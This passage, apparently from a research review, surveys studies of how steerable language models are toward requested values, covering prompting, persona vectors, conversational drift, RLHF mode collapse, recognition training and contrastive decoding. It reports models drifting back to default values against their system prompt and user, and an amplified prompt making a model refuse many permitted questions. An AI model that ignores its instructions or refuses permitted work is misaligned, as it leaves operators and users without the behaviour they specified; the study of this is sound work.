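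| Strongly steerable | Grok 4, Gemma-3-27B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GLM-4-32B |

When the prompt asked them to reject benevolence or universalism (concern for everyone's welfare), the weakly steerable models stayed close to their defaults. The strongly steerable ones moved a long way in both directions. Gemma-3-27B was also the judge, so its place in the top group is somewhat less certain, although scores varied only modestly with other judges. Most of these models now have successors, so the ranking may be out of date.

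Lowering a value was generally harder than raising it. The table shows average scores on one set of questions.

| Value | Prompt to reject it | Prompt to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | −3.3 | 6.5 |
| Humility | 2.5 | 6.7 |
| Conformity | 4.7 | 7.1 |
| Face (protecting one's public image) | 5.1 | 7.6 |

A model playing someone who rejects conformity still gave answers that clearly supported it. Support for hedonism and most of the rights also rose reliably on request but was hard to lower. Support for security was easier to lower than to raise, because the default answers already supported it strongly. Some of the asymmetry therefore depends on a model's default answers.

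Rewording the request to reject conformity made a large difference. Asking models to reject its two components, one about rules and one about other people, lowered the average from 4.7 to −1.7. The models could evidently express the view, but the direct request did not elicit it. A community that opposes something may get better results by describing it in detail than by naming it.

The prompts used the words "strongly" or "slightly" rather than a number, so these results show how far and in which direction models moved better than they show whether models reached the requested intensity. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that models did not always reach the intended intensity, especially when asked to reject a value.

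### Traits that resist steering

Models still show some resistance when researchers change their internal activity directly instead of prompting them. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) tested 53 traits in two open models using persona vectors. A persona vector is the average difference in a model's internal activity between answers written with a trait, such as sarcasm, and answers written without it. The researchers added this vector to the model's activity at increasing strength while it wrote new answers, and a judge scored the trait from 0 to 100.

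A trait counted as natural if it scored at least 70 without steering and rose by no more than 10 points with it. A trait was steerable if it started below 70 and rose by at least 10 points. It was intractable if it started below 70 and hardly rose, or if the method produced no usable vector for it.

| Model | Natural | Steerable | Intractable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 24 | 28 | 1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 29 | 18 | 5 |

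The second row leaves out one trait, evil, because gpt-oss-20b refused to write the examples needed to compute its vector. Resistance depends on the model as well as the trait. Four of gpt-oss-20b's five intractable traits came from a list of general personality and style traits, none of which was intractable in Qwen3-8B.

Zeng and colleagues only tried to strengthen traits. A trait that already scores 95 cannot rise by more than five points, so "natural" does not mean that a model would keep the trait if asked to drop it. Most of the traits also concern manner or competence, such as patience and resourcefulness, so they offer little evidence on whether a model can argue from an unfamiliar moral view.

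### Several values in one request

A real value profile contains more than one value. When Kim and colleagues asked models to adopt two similar values together, the effects roughly added up, but opposed values interfered with each other. When told to strongly reject both conformity and hedonism, models often lowered one a lot and the other only slightly, or even raised the other a little.

Prompts with five values specified strong support for one, mild support for two, mild rejection of one and strong rejection of another. The strongly supported value largely determined the answer. Models usually reduced their support for the values they were meant to reject without opposing them, and sometimes reduced their support for a value they were meant to favour. For example, strong support for universalism could reduce support for conformity even when the prompt specified more conformity. If the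 disability organisation's profile put access first and included mild support for quieter streets, the preference for quieter streets might have little effect.

Profiles with several values can still be useful. Kim and colleagues used 5 per cent of the OpinionQA survey data to build profiles of 22 demographic groups, then had models predict each group's most common answers to other questions. Phi-4's accuracy was 51.2 per cent when the prompt only named the group and 55.7 per cent when it included the profile. Qwen3-32B and GLM-4-32B improved by 2.5 and 2.3 points. Phi-4 gained the most although it was one of the two least steerable models in the main test, so a model that is hard to steer towards rejecting benevolence may still use an ordinary profile well.

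### Describing a person instead of stating values

Many prompts describe a person's background and leave the model to infer their values. In *Inertia in Moral and Value Judgments of Large Language Models*, Lee, Lee and Cho (2026) gave seven models from 2023 and 2024 randomly generated personas, with traits such as age, sex, income, religion and country. The models then answered two psychological questionnaires on a six-point scale. Answers about avoiding harm and about fairness leaned the same way whatever persona a model received.

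Their inertia index measures how concentrated the answers are:

I = 1 − H / log₂ 6.

Here H is the entropy of the answers, which measures how widely they spread over the six options. The index is 1 if every persona gives the same answer and 0 if the answers are evenly spread. An even split between two options gives 0.61. The researchers also measured how much the distribution of answers changed when they added personas, on a scale where 0 means no change.

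| Moral foundation | Inertia index | Change from no persona | Answers in the two most common options (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 0.50 | 0.29 | 91 |
| Harm | 0.46 | 0.29 | 89 |
| Loyalty to one's group | 0.20 | 0.47 | 68 |
| Authority | 0.19 | 0.48 | 66 |
| Purity | 0.17 | 0.43 | 62 |

Lee and colleagues interpret this as a limit on steering, but the personas didn't specify a different view of harm. A farm manager's age and income give a model no reason to think he approves of cruelty to animals. Without answers from real people with the same backgrounds, it is hard to say how much the models' answers should have varied. Larger shifts are not always better either. In three models, support for tradition rose from 2.48 for non-religious personas to 4.32 for Orthodox Christian ones, and the researchers note that this may partly be a stereotype.

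A model has a clearer reason to change its answer when a believer asks it for advice. *FaithfulBench* (Kadous, Olsen and colleagues, 2026) contains 555 dilemmas written for eight traditions, one of them secular philosophy. Two language models scored the advice using guidance based on each tradition's texts. Scores ran from −1, for advice that went against the tradition, to +1, for advice that a wise companion from the tradition would endorse. The tested models received either no information about the user's faith, one line identifying the user as a practising adherent, or a one-page guide to giving advice within the tradition. These are the average scores after the user had pushed back once.

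| Model | Faith unstated | Faith stated in one line | One-page guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.51 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Inkling | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.35 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.09 | 0.54 | 0.91 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.42 | −0.12 | 0.37 |

The first column measures the models' defaults, and the other two measure steerability. Qwen3-235B moved 0.79 points between the first and last columns and Claude Sonnet 5 moved only 0.44, but Claude's advice ended much closer to what the traditions called for. Ranking the two models by how far they moved would therefore put Qwen first, despite its less faithful advice.

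Kadous and colleagues describe the default as secular and therapeutic. In one case, a man's weekly meeting clashed with Friday congregational prayer. Inkling correctly explained that the prayer was a distinct obligation, then told him only he could decide whether to put it off. When no faith was stated, the average score for Sunni Islam and Roman Catholicism was slightly below zero. It rose to 0.71 with the guides, compared with 0.85 for Buddhism, Taoism and secular philosophy. The remaining gap could come from models' reluctance to state binding rules or from stricter marking guidance, but the data are not enough to tell which.

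The scores with a guide may be somewhat too high, because the judges read the same guide as the models. One judge, Gemini 3.6 Flash, was also one of the models tested, and no human raters scored the answers. For Protestantism, the researchers kept only questions on which seven branches gave the same practical advice, so the test does not show whether a model can follow one branch where it disagrees with another.

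### Constitutions in a system prompt

In *MedConstBench*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested ten open models with three texts on medical ethics. They put each text, which they call a "constitution", in the system prompt and did not train any model on it. One text came from the American Medical Association (AMA), one came from the World Health Organization's guidance on AI, and the third was a short prompt to do no harm.

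The models answered 400 clinical dilemmas and 400 questions from an existing benchmark. The other nine models scored each answer from 0 to 2 on each of four principles of medical ethics. The table shows average scores on the dilemmas for three of the principles. Scores for the fourth, actively helping the patient, were already close to the maximum and changed little.

| System prompt | Autonomy | Avoiding harm | Justice |
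|---|---|---|---|
| No constitution | 1.64 | 1.77 | 1.36 |
| AMA | 1.73 | 1.79 | 1.42 |
| World Health Organization | 1.73 | 1.77 | 1.53 |
| Do no harm | 1.58 | 1.80 | 1.33 |

The do-no-harm prompt raised the score for avoiding harm by only about 0.02 and lowered autonomy by 0.06. The World Health Organization's text, which emphasises equitable access, raised the justice score the most. Eight of the ten models got their highest overall score on the dilemmas with this text, but Llama-3-8B's score fell from 1.57 to 1.25. The AMA's text raised that model's score to 1.67, so not every ethical code made it do worse.

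These scores measure how fully an answer covers the four principles, not how closely it follows the text in the prompt. An answer could lose points for putting one principle above another even if the prompt called for it. The benchmark therefore shows that including a code in the prompt can change a model's priorities, sometimes for the worse, but not that the model has adopted the code's values.

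### Whether the shift lasts

In a smaller experiment, Kim and colleagues gave two models a single instruction at the start of a conversation, either to strongly value or to strongly reject benevolence, and then asked them 100 questions. The effect of both instructions gradually faded towards neutral, slightly faster for the instruction to reject benevolence.

Users can also push a model towards values that differ from the developer's instructions. In *Model vs. User*, Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026) had three assistants hold ten-turn conversations with another language model playing a user. Each conversation set self-direction against security, or universalism against power. A linear probe, which is a simple formula, estimated the values expressed in the conversation from the assistant's internal activity. At each turn t, the researchers subtracted one value's score from the other's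 to get A_t. They reported the average of A_t over the conversation and the net drift, A_10 − A_1.

By default, the assistants favoured self-direction over security and, less strongly, universalism over power. The researchers then gave the assistant one value to promote and the user the opposite one. On average over the conversation, the value the assistant already favoured came out ahead in 39 of 48 comparisons, whether the assistant or the user was promoting it.

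Models sometimes returned to their default values even when the system prompt and the user favoured the same alternative. In one condition, the system prompt instructed Llama-3.1-8B to promote power, and the user pushed for power too. The model moved towards power for three or four turns, then reversed, and by turn 7 it favoured universalism again. Qwen3-14B was an exception on the trade-off between security and self-direction, where it did not drift back to self-direction.

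An average can hide changes like these. When a system prompt told Qwen3-14B to promote self-direction and the user pushed for security, A_t was 2.10 on the first turn and between 0.1 and 0.4 on every later turn. If the later scores were all 0.25, the average would still be above 0.4, even though most of the effect disappeared after the first answer.

Liscio and colleagues also tried activation steering, which adds numbers to a model's internal activity, as persona vectors do. When the assistant and user promoted the same value, steered models usually drifted back less than models given a system prompt, but steering could make their answers incoherent. A judge scored coherence from 0 to 100.

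| Value promoted | Qwen3-14B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | 86.0 | 24.5 | 68.1 |
| Power | 61.1 | 84.8 | 91.7 |
| Self-direction | 87.7 | 91.0 | 92.5 |
| Security | 25.0 | 28.5 | 79.3 |

With system prompts, coherence stayed between 78 and 93 in these conditions. The lowest scores in the table come from text that fell into repetitive loops. The Llama models broke down even when steered towards universalism, so steering against a model's default values does not fully explain the failures. A developer would at least notice these failures, but might miss a model drifting away from its system prompt because it still writes fluently.

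The probe is only moderately accurate, and nobody checked its scores on these conversations against human judgement. The conversations also used a simulated user, and real people may push harder or change the subject.

FaithfulBench pressured models with a single objection from the user. When the prompt stated the faith in one line, models partly gave up about one in six of their correct first answers. With the one-page guide, three of the five models gave up almost none. This suggests that a fuller statement of values helps a model keep to those values as well as identify them.

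Not every such change is clearly a failure. In one dilemma, a practising Catholic had to decide about assisted dying for a terminally ill father. GPT-5.6 Terra first gave advice that the judge scored +1. The user then asked it to set the faith aside and say what was sensible, and its secular answer scored −1. By the benchmark's standard, the model had abandoned the user's faith, but it had also followed the user's latest instruction, as steerability normally requires. Developers have to decide whether to treat a stated faith as a lasting commitment or as something the user can change at any time.

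### Refusing a view and failing to represent it

A model's answers may stay near its default because it refuses a request on safety grounds or because it accepts but carries the request out badly. Kim and colleagues asked models to play someone who strongly rejects the well-being of people close to them and must choose between donating to charity and buying a luxury. Claude 4 Sonnet declined because the role could normalise harmful attitudes. Phi-4 ignored the role and suggested splitting the money. Qwen3-32B gave the money away, with the confused explanation that its values required it to act against the interests of those close to it.

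The two weakly steerable models thus failed in different ways. Claude's refusal rate on benevolence and universalism was more than 20 per cent higher than other models', while Phi-4's was among the lowest. Refusals became more common as prompts asked for stronger rejection of a value. Few communities would want an assistant that despises their families, so Claude's resistance here is weak evidence that it would treat a legitimate minority view unfairly.

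The prayer and assisted-dying cases are more worrying for communities. The models did not refuse in these cases, so a count of refusals would have missed the problem.

Lee and colleagues suggest that inertia on harm and fairness is mostly desirable, and that inertia on tradition, authority and loyalty is a concern. That is a reasonable first guide, but the name of a value doesn't show whether a view based on it is legitimate. For example, people on both sides of the assisted-dying debate want to prevent harm, but they disagree about what counts as harm.

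To find out why a model fails to adopt a group's view, researchers could ask it to describe how the group sees an issue, then to give advice from that position, and have members of the group check both answers. A poor description would suggest that the model does not understand the view. If the description is good but the model refuses to give the advice, a safety rule is probably the cause. If it gives its default advice instead, the steering has probably failed.

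### Evidence about models trained for value steering

None of these six studies compared the same model before and after training it to follow value profiles, but their results provide a baseline for judging such training. If a one-page guide already brings Claude Sonnet 5 to 0.95, training can add little for that model on that test, but it could add much more for Qwen3-235B.

The results from prompting do not show that trained models would share the same weaknesses. Guo and colleagues' COUPLE experiments suggest that training can help models adopt requested values, since a small Llama model matched the requested priorities more closely after training. The experiments did not test long conversations or users who argued for other values, so the improvement might fade after a few turns, as the shifts produced by prompting did.

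The closest comparison in VALUEFLOW is with Modular Pluralism, which uses separately trained community models as advisers. With Qwen3-32B, Modular Pluralism predicted groups' survey answers with 39.3 per cent accuracy, compared with 56.6 per cent for a prompt that only named the group. But the large model that used the advice had not been trained in value steering, so the result is weak evidence of how well a model trained to follow profiles itself would do. A direct test would give the same model the same profiles before and after such training, ask it to support and to reject each value, and score its tenth answer as well as its first.

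## Why training pulls models back to a default, and what counters it

Reinforcement learning gives a model two goals that conflict. It should earn a high reward, but it should also stay close to the base model, which here means the model as it was before this training. In the standard form, which Dierking and colleagues use, training maximises

E[r(x, y)] − (1/β) KL(π ‖ π_base).

Here r is the reward for answer y to prompt x, π is the policy, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policy and the base model. A larger β means a weaker penalty for diverging from the base model. The β in the DPO loss given earlier is the reciprocal of this one, so 0.1 there corresponds to 10 here.

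The policy that does best under this objective is

π*(y|x) = π_base(y|x) exp(β r(x, y)) / Z,

where Z rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Training multiplies each answer's base probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. If one answer earns Δ more than another, the odds between them grow by a factor of exp(βΔ).

Suppose a reward model scores answers that allow taxis into the car-free streets 0.3 higher than answers that ban them. That gap corresponds to 57 per cent of people preferring the answers that allow taxis. The table shows how often the best policy would allow taxis, for two base models.

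| β | Odds multiplied by | Base model allows taxis half the time (per cent after training) | Base model allows taxis 5 per cent of the time (per cent after training) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.35 | 57.4 | 6.6 |
| 10 | 20 | 95.3 | 51.4 |
| 20 | 403 | 99.8 | 95.5 |

When the base model starts evenly split and β is 1, the trained model reproduces the 57 per cent. When β is 10, it magnifies a slight majority, much as DPO did in the earlier example. The last column shows that the result also depends on which way the base model already leans, and that light training may not overcome that leaning.

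Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, trace the distortion to the base model. Even a reward model that represented people's preferences perfectly would not produce a policy that matched them, because the base model usually favors one of two answers. In their tests, it usually gave nearly all the probability to one answer in a pair, possibly because the answers differed in length. They call the extreme case, in which the minority's view disappears, preference collapse.

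One remedy replaces the penalty for leaving the base model with a bonus for varied answers, so that the best policy reproduces the reward model's preferences. The first version made a small model write near-gibberish, because it rewarded variety among all possible strings of words, most of which are meaningless. The revised version applied the bonus only to answers that the base model found reasonably likely. In tests on two models that are now old, it reduced the mismatch with the reward model's preferences by 29 per cent and 41 per cent.

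*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead traces the problem to reward maximisation, which the penalty only limits. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability, so that the model gives each answer with a probability proportional to its reward. The two explanations concern different factors in the same formula, the base probability and the exponential. Either can leave a minority view with almost no probability.

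### Training on one side of a disagreement

The formula describes only a model's default. Dierking and colleagues trained models towards one side of a disagreement and tested them repeatedly during training to find out whether they stayed steerable.

They used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers. GPT-4 wrote the questions and research students checked them. The questions cover six dimensions on which the social psychologist Geert Hofstede compared national cultures.

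| Dimension | One side | Other side |
|---|---|---|
| Power distance | Give everyone an equal voice | Defer to leaders |
| Individualism | Put the group first | Put personal goals first |
| Uncertainty avoidance | Leave plans open | Set plans in advance |
| Achievement | Value care and quality of life | Value competition and status |
| Time orientation | Favour nearer-term outcomes | Persist and save for the future |
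| Indulgence | Limit enjoyment through social norms | Allow people to enjoy themselves freely |

For each dimension, the researchers trained one copy of a model towards each side, which made twelve copies. They trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 to imitate the favoured answers. They also used DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and reinforcement learning with a reward model on Llama-3.1. All the training used multiple-choice questions. The researchers held out about half of them for testing, including every question about work or family.

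They measured each model's default, steerability and recognition. The default was how often the model chose the trained side when the prompt named no perspective. To test steerability, they stated a principle in the prompt and told the model to follow it without exception. A question counted as steerable only if the model chose the right answer under each of two opposing principles, so a model that ignored the instruction scored zero. To test recognition, they asked the model only to say which answer matched a stated principle, and it again had to be right for both sides.

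The table shows the averages for Llama-3.1. The last column describes a further stage of training, explained below.

| Measure | Before training (per cent) | After imitating one side (per cent) | After recognition training (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the trained side by default | 50 | 100 | 90 |
| Follows both sides on request | 88 | 0.9 | 95 |
| Recognises both sides' answers | 76 | 11 | 94 |

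The first figure is 50 because half the copies were trained towards one side and half towards the other. The default shifted within a small fraction of the first pass through the data. Steerability fell to 27 per cent after 48 updates and to almost nothing by the end. The other two models followed the same pattern.

The results were nearly the same for questions about work and family, which the models had never trained on. A model trained to choose a fixed itinerary for a holiday also chose structure in questions about work. This suggests that training changed how the models treated the value in general, not just their answers to particular questions.

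### The loss in written answers

A resident is more likely to ask a model for an argument than to ask it to choose between A and B, so Dierking and colleagues removed the answer options. They had GPT-5.6 Luna rate the models' written answers from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral and 7 is full support for the side in question.

Llama's default answers moved towards the trained side, from 4.0 to 6.1, although it had never trained on a written answer. When it was told to argue for the opposite side, its score fell from 6.3 before training to 5.1 afterwards. It argued less convincingly, but still for the requested side on average. But in the multiple-choice test, it almost never chose that side's answer.

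The near-total loss in the table is therefore partly specific to the training format. The drop from 6.3 to 5.1 is more relevant to a community that wants help writing a letter, while the multiple-choice result is more relevant to a judge or an automated system that has to pick between options.

### Lighter training and mixed labels

DPO gives the clearest evidence that a model can have a strong default and remain steerable. GPT-4.1 mini's default moved almost completely to the trained side at every β that Dierking and colleagues tried. But the model still followed both sides on more than 80 per cent of questions at β = 0.5, compared with under 25 per cent at β = 20. A developer who wants a particular default may be able to get it with light training and keep most of the model's steerability.

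The results of reinforcement learning on Llama are harder to interpret. The trained side won on 52 per cent of questions when β was 5, 69 per cent when it was 20, and about 90 per cent or more at most settings from 50 upwards. At low values of β, models tended to stay on the side the base model had favoured, as the formula predicts when that leaning is strong enough. In the multiple-choice test, steerability also fell faster at higher values of β.

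In written answers, however, steerability fell as training went on, but did not fall as β rose. Models trained at a β of 10 ended with a score of 4.3, while those trained at 1,000 ended with 5.4. The multiple-choice scores at low β are also weak evidence. At a β of 10, the models gave the letters A and B a combined probability of only 13 per cent, so the test compared two answers they were unlikely to give.

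The researchers also added disagreement to the reward model's training data by reversing the preferred answer on a random 25 or 45 per cent of the questions. With a quarter reversed, the reward model still scored the majority's side higher on nearly every question. At a β of 1,000, the policy chose that side 93 per cent of the time, about the same as with unanimous labels. A minority that supplied a quarter of the labels would have had almost no effect on the default.

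With 45 per cent reversed, the policy chose the majority's side 70 per cent of the time. The reward model was much less consistent, and its scores for the two answers typically differed by 0.01 or less. But at a β of 1,000, a gap of 0.01 multiplies the odds by about 22,000, so even an almost accidental preference can determine which answer the policy chooses.

Each setting had only one training run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. The experiment also isolates a single value, whereas developers usually train on many goals at once. It shows that one-sided training can cause these losses, but not how much of deployed models' resistance to steering comes from such training.

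### Failing to recognise the other side's answer

A model may fail to follow an instruction because it can't identify the answer the instruction calls for, or it may identify that answer and still give another. Dierking and colleagues separated these cases by comparing steerability with recognition on the same questions. In most steering failures, the model also failed to recognize the right answer, but in a smaller number it recognized the answer and didn't choose it when told to.

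The twelve Llama copies that had lost almost all their steerability were then trained only on recognition. Each example gave a principle from one of the two sides, a question and two answers, and the model learned to pick the answer that fitted the principle. None of the examples told the model to adopt a view. Steerability rose from under 1 per cent to 95 per cent, and in written answers it ended slightly above its original level. The default mostly stayed where the earlier training had put it, although in one of the twelve copies the share of answers on the trained side fell to 35 per cent.

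This result is promising because a developer could restore steerability without giving up the chosen default. The researchers warn, however, that the recognition and steering prompts have similar wording, so some of the recovery may come from practice on a closely related task. Seven of the twelve restored copies also gave A and B less than 20 per cent of the probability combined. The other five gave the letters at least half and still averaged 95 per cent on steerability, so the low probabilities don't explain the recovery. However, one of the twelve copies gave a usable written answer only about a fifth of the time.

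It is less certain that losing recognition causes the loss of steerability. Before training, Llama followed both sides on 88 per cent of questions but recognised both on only 76 per cent, so on at least 12 per cent of questions it could follow both sides without recognising both.

A second experiment raises the same doubt. The researchers used survey questions on which very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans gave opposite answers, and trained Llama towards one group at a time. Steerability fell from 46 to 31 per cent, but recognition rose from 13 to 33 per cent, so the two abilities didn't decline together. Recognition training then raised both to about 65 per cent. The remedy therefore worked on real political disagreements too, though not as completely.

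### Training on several value profiles

The one-sided experiment rewarded the same side whatever the prompt said. If the developer adds a value statement s to the prompt and to the reward, as in the conditional training described earlier, the best policy becomes

π*(y|s, x) = π_base(y|s, x) exp(β r(s, x, y)) / Z.

Now the amplification can make the model more steerable. Suppose answers that allow taxis score 0.3 higher under the disability organisation's statement and 0.3 lower under the residents' association's. Starting from even odds with a β of 10, the model would allow taxis 95 per cent of the time for the organisation and 5 per cent for the association.

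Training would amplify a judge's mistakes in the same way. If the judge's own leaning shifted the association's gap to 0.1 in favour of taxis, the model would recommend taxis 73 per cent of the time to the group that opposes them. The formula also does not predict how the model will treat profiles missing from the training data, or what its default will be when a prompt contains no profile. Both depend on how the model generalises.

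The closest large experiment is *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025), which first compared the pretrained and post-trained versions of Gemma-3-12B, Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models were given several examples, such as one person's survey answers, and had to predict the next one. Post-training significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. On tests of general ability that also supplied examples, it raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 2. The models could still learn a task from examples but had become worse at adapting to a particular person.

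Accuracy sometimes fell only slightly, as with Gemma's drop from 42.1 to 40.4 per cent on World Values Survey answers. Its confidence changed much more, because the post-trained model gave very little probability to answers that people chose.

Sorensen and colleagues then trained the pretrained models on more than 40 sources of varied data, many of which record individual people's opinions or preferences. Each training sequence described a task and gave a series of examples in random order. The model learned to predict each output from the description and the examples before it. On data from new sources, the resulting models were usually about as steerable as the pretrained ones and sometimes more so. Training the post-trained versions the same way removed most of the damage from post-training, which suggests that varied training can repair steerability as well as preserve it.

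However, the gain in steerability may have come more from learning to use the examples in the prompt than from the variety of people whose opinions they recorded. Models trained on an equally small amount of ordinary data about knowledge and skills, in the same format, were about as steerable. The varied data helped mainly with producing a wide range of answers and matching the spread of opinion in a population.

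Neither of these studies, nor the earlier work on value statements in prompts, directly tests whether training on several value profiles prevents the loss that one-sided training causes. Recognition training comes close because it teaches a model that the right answer depends on the stated principle. But it repaired models after the loss had occurred, and it covered only the two sides of one dimension at a time. Lee, Park and colleagues did not compare Janus with a copy trained on one side of a moral disagreement.

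CDEval would suit such a comparison. Researchers could train one copy of a model on one side only, a second on both sides with the principle in the prompt, and a third on both sides without it, using the same number of updates and the same β for all three. Testing the copies on a dimension none was trained on would show whether the second had learned to follow values in general or only the two it had practised.

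### Holding the default near a chosen mix

Recognition training leaves a one-sided default in place. Dierking and colleagues also propose a way to prevent such a default from forming. The developer chooses a target q, which states how often each perspective should appear when a prompt doesn't ask for one. Training then maximises the usual objective with an extra penalty:

E[r(x, y)] − (1/β) KL(π ‖ π_base) − (1/η) KL(p ‖ q).

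Here p is the mix of perspectives in the model's answers, and a smaller η makes the penalty stronger. The researchers prove that the best policy has the mix

p(s) ∝ p_RLHF(s)^(1−α) q(s)^α, with α = β / (β + η),

where s now stands for a perspective and p_RLHF is the mix that ordinary training would produce. The result lies between that mix and the target, and α determines how close it comes to the target.

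Suppose ordinary training would make a model favour taxis 95 per cent of the time, and the city wants an even split. With an α of 0.5, the formula takes the square root of each share, giving 0.975 and 0.224. The even target affects both equally, so rescaling them to add up to one gives about 81 and 19 per cent.

| α | Favours taxis (per cent) | Opposes taxis (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95 | 5 |
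| 0.5 | 81 | 19 |
| 0.8 | 64 | 36 |
| 1 | 50 | 50 |

The penalty changes how often each perspective appears but not the proportions of different answers within it. If four fifths of the answers against taxis originally suggested benches and one fifth suggested fines, those proportions would stay the same after the penalty made answers against taxis more common. The model can therefore still learn from the reward which arguments for a view are better.

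The penalty also limits how much training amplifies small gaps in reward. In ordinary training, any gap drives the losing view towards zero as β grows. With the penalty, an even target, an η of 1 and a gap of 0.3, the favoured view would approach 57 per cent. Raising η to 10 weakens the penalty, and the favoured view would then approach 95 per cent.

The researchers put this into practice with a method called stance-distribution matching. One judge decides whether a question bears on the chosen dimension, and another rates each answer's stance from 1 to 7. The method tracks recent ratings and gives a bonus to answers whose stances appear too rarely. For example, if the target for a stance is 25 per cent but only 10 per cent of recent answers take it, an answer with that stance gets a bonus of log(0.25/0.10), or about 0.9. If 40 per cent of recent answers take it, the answer gets a penalty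 of about 0.5.

The record pools the ratings from all relevant questions, which is a looser standard than the theory sets. A model could meet an even target overall by always supporting taxis and always opposing delivery vans. Dierking and colleagues consider the pooled target more natural, since few users ask the same question repeatedly. But a resident who asks such a model only about taxis would always get an answer that supports them.

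This method has had only a preliminary test. In each of two runs, a reward model pushed a Llama-3 model towards one side of one dimension while the method steered it towards a target on another. In the first run, the model's probability of choosing the rewarded side rose from 43 to 97 per cent, and its distance from the target on the other dimension, power distance, fell from 0.58 to 0.24. In the second run, the distance from the target fell from 1.12 to 0.67, mainly because the model gave fewer neutral answers. The researchers didn't test the harder case, in which the reward and the target are on the same dimension.

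Both runs also depend on one model to rate stance, so if that judge misread a community's view, training would move the default toward the wrong mix. The researchers did not test whether the models became easier to steer.

### Strengthening the prompt

Developers can also leave the trained model alone and increase the influence of its instructions. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, do this with contrastive decoding. At each step, the model calculates its scores for every possible next token twice, once with the chosen system prompt and once with a default prompt such as "You are a helpful assistant". The method then combines the two sets of scores:

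z = z_chosen + k (z_chosen − z_default).

The scores z determine the probability of each token, and k sets how much to exaggerate the difference. When k is 0, the model answers normally.

Suppose a model is asked a yes-or-no question about taxis. It says yes 80 per cent of the time with the default prompt and 60 per cent with the residents' association's statement, so the model still usually gives the answer the association opposes. With a k of 1, the share of yes answers falls to 36 per cent, and with a k of 2, to 17 per cent.

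Dong and colleagues tested five open models. One benchmark, with a maximum score of 1, measures how far statements about a persona move a model's answers on personality, politics, ethics and risk. With a single statement, contrastive decoding at k = 2 raised Qwen-2.5-7B's score from 0.60 to 0.73 and Llama-3.1-8B's from 0.76 to 0.87. Giving Qwen five statements without contrastive decoding raised its score to 0.85, so a community may gain more from describing its values fully than from amplifying one statement.

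The method was most effective when an instruction went against the models' training as helpful assistants. Qwen-2.5-14B normally still answered 91 per cent of problems correctly when told to play a student who struggles with mathematics, but with a k of 2 this fell to 11 per cent. Its accuracy when told to play a strong student also fell, from 92.5 to 75.5 per cent.

Exaggerating an instruction can also make a model apply it too widely. In another test, models had to help with one subject and refuse all others. Llama-3.1-8B accepted 99 per cent of permitted questions normally, 73 per cent with a k of 1 and 44 per cent with a k of 2, although the paper's text describes acceptance as stable. Replacing the default prompt with a description of the unwanted behaviour (answering everything regardless of role) kept Llama's acceptance above 96 per cent, but the model then refused fewer forbidden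 questions at the same settings.

Contrastive decoding roughly doubles the computation for each answer and requires access to the model's token scores, which companies often don't provide. It also can't create an effect that the prompt doesn't already have. If the model in the taxi example said yes 80 per cent of the time with either prompt, the difference between the scores would be zero and no value of k would change the answer. Dong and colleagues didn't test models trained towards one side of a value, so we don't know whether such models still respond to an opposing statement enough for the method to help.
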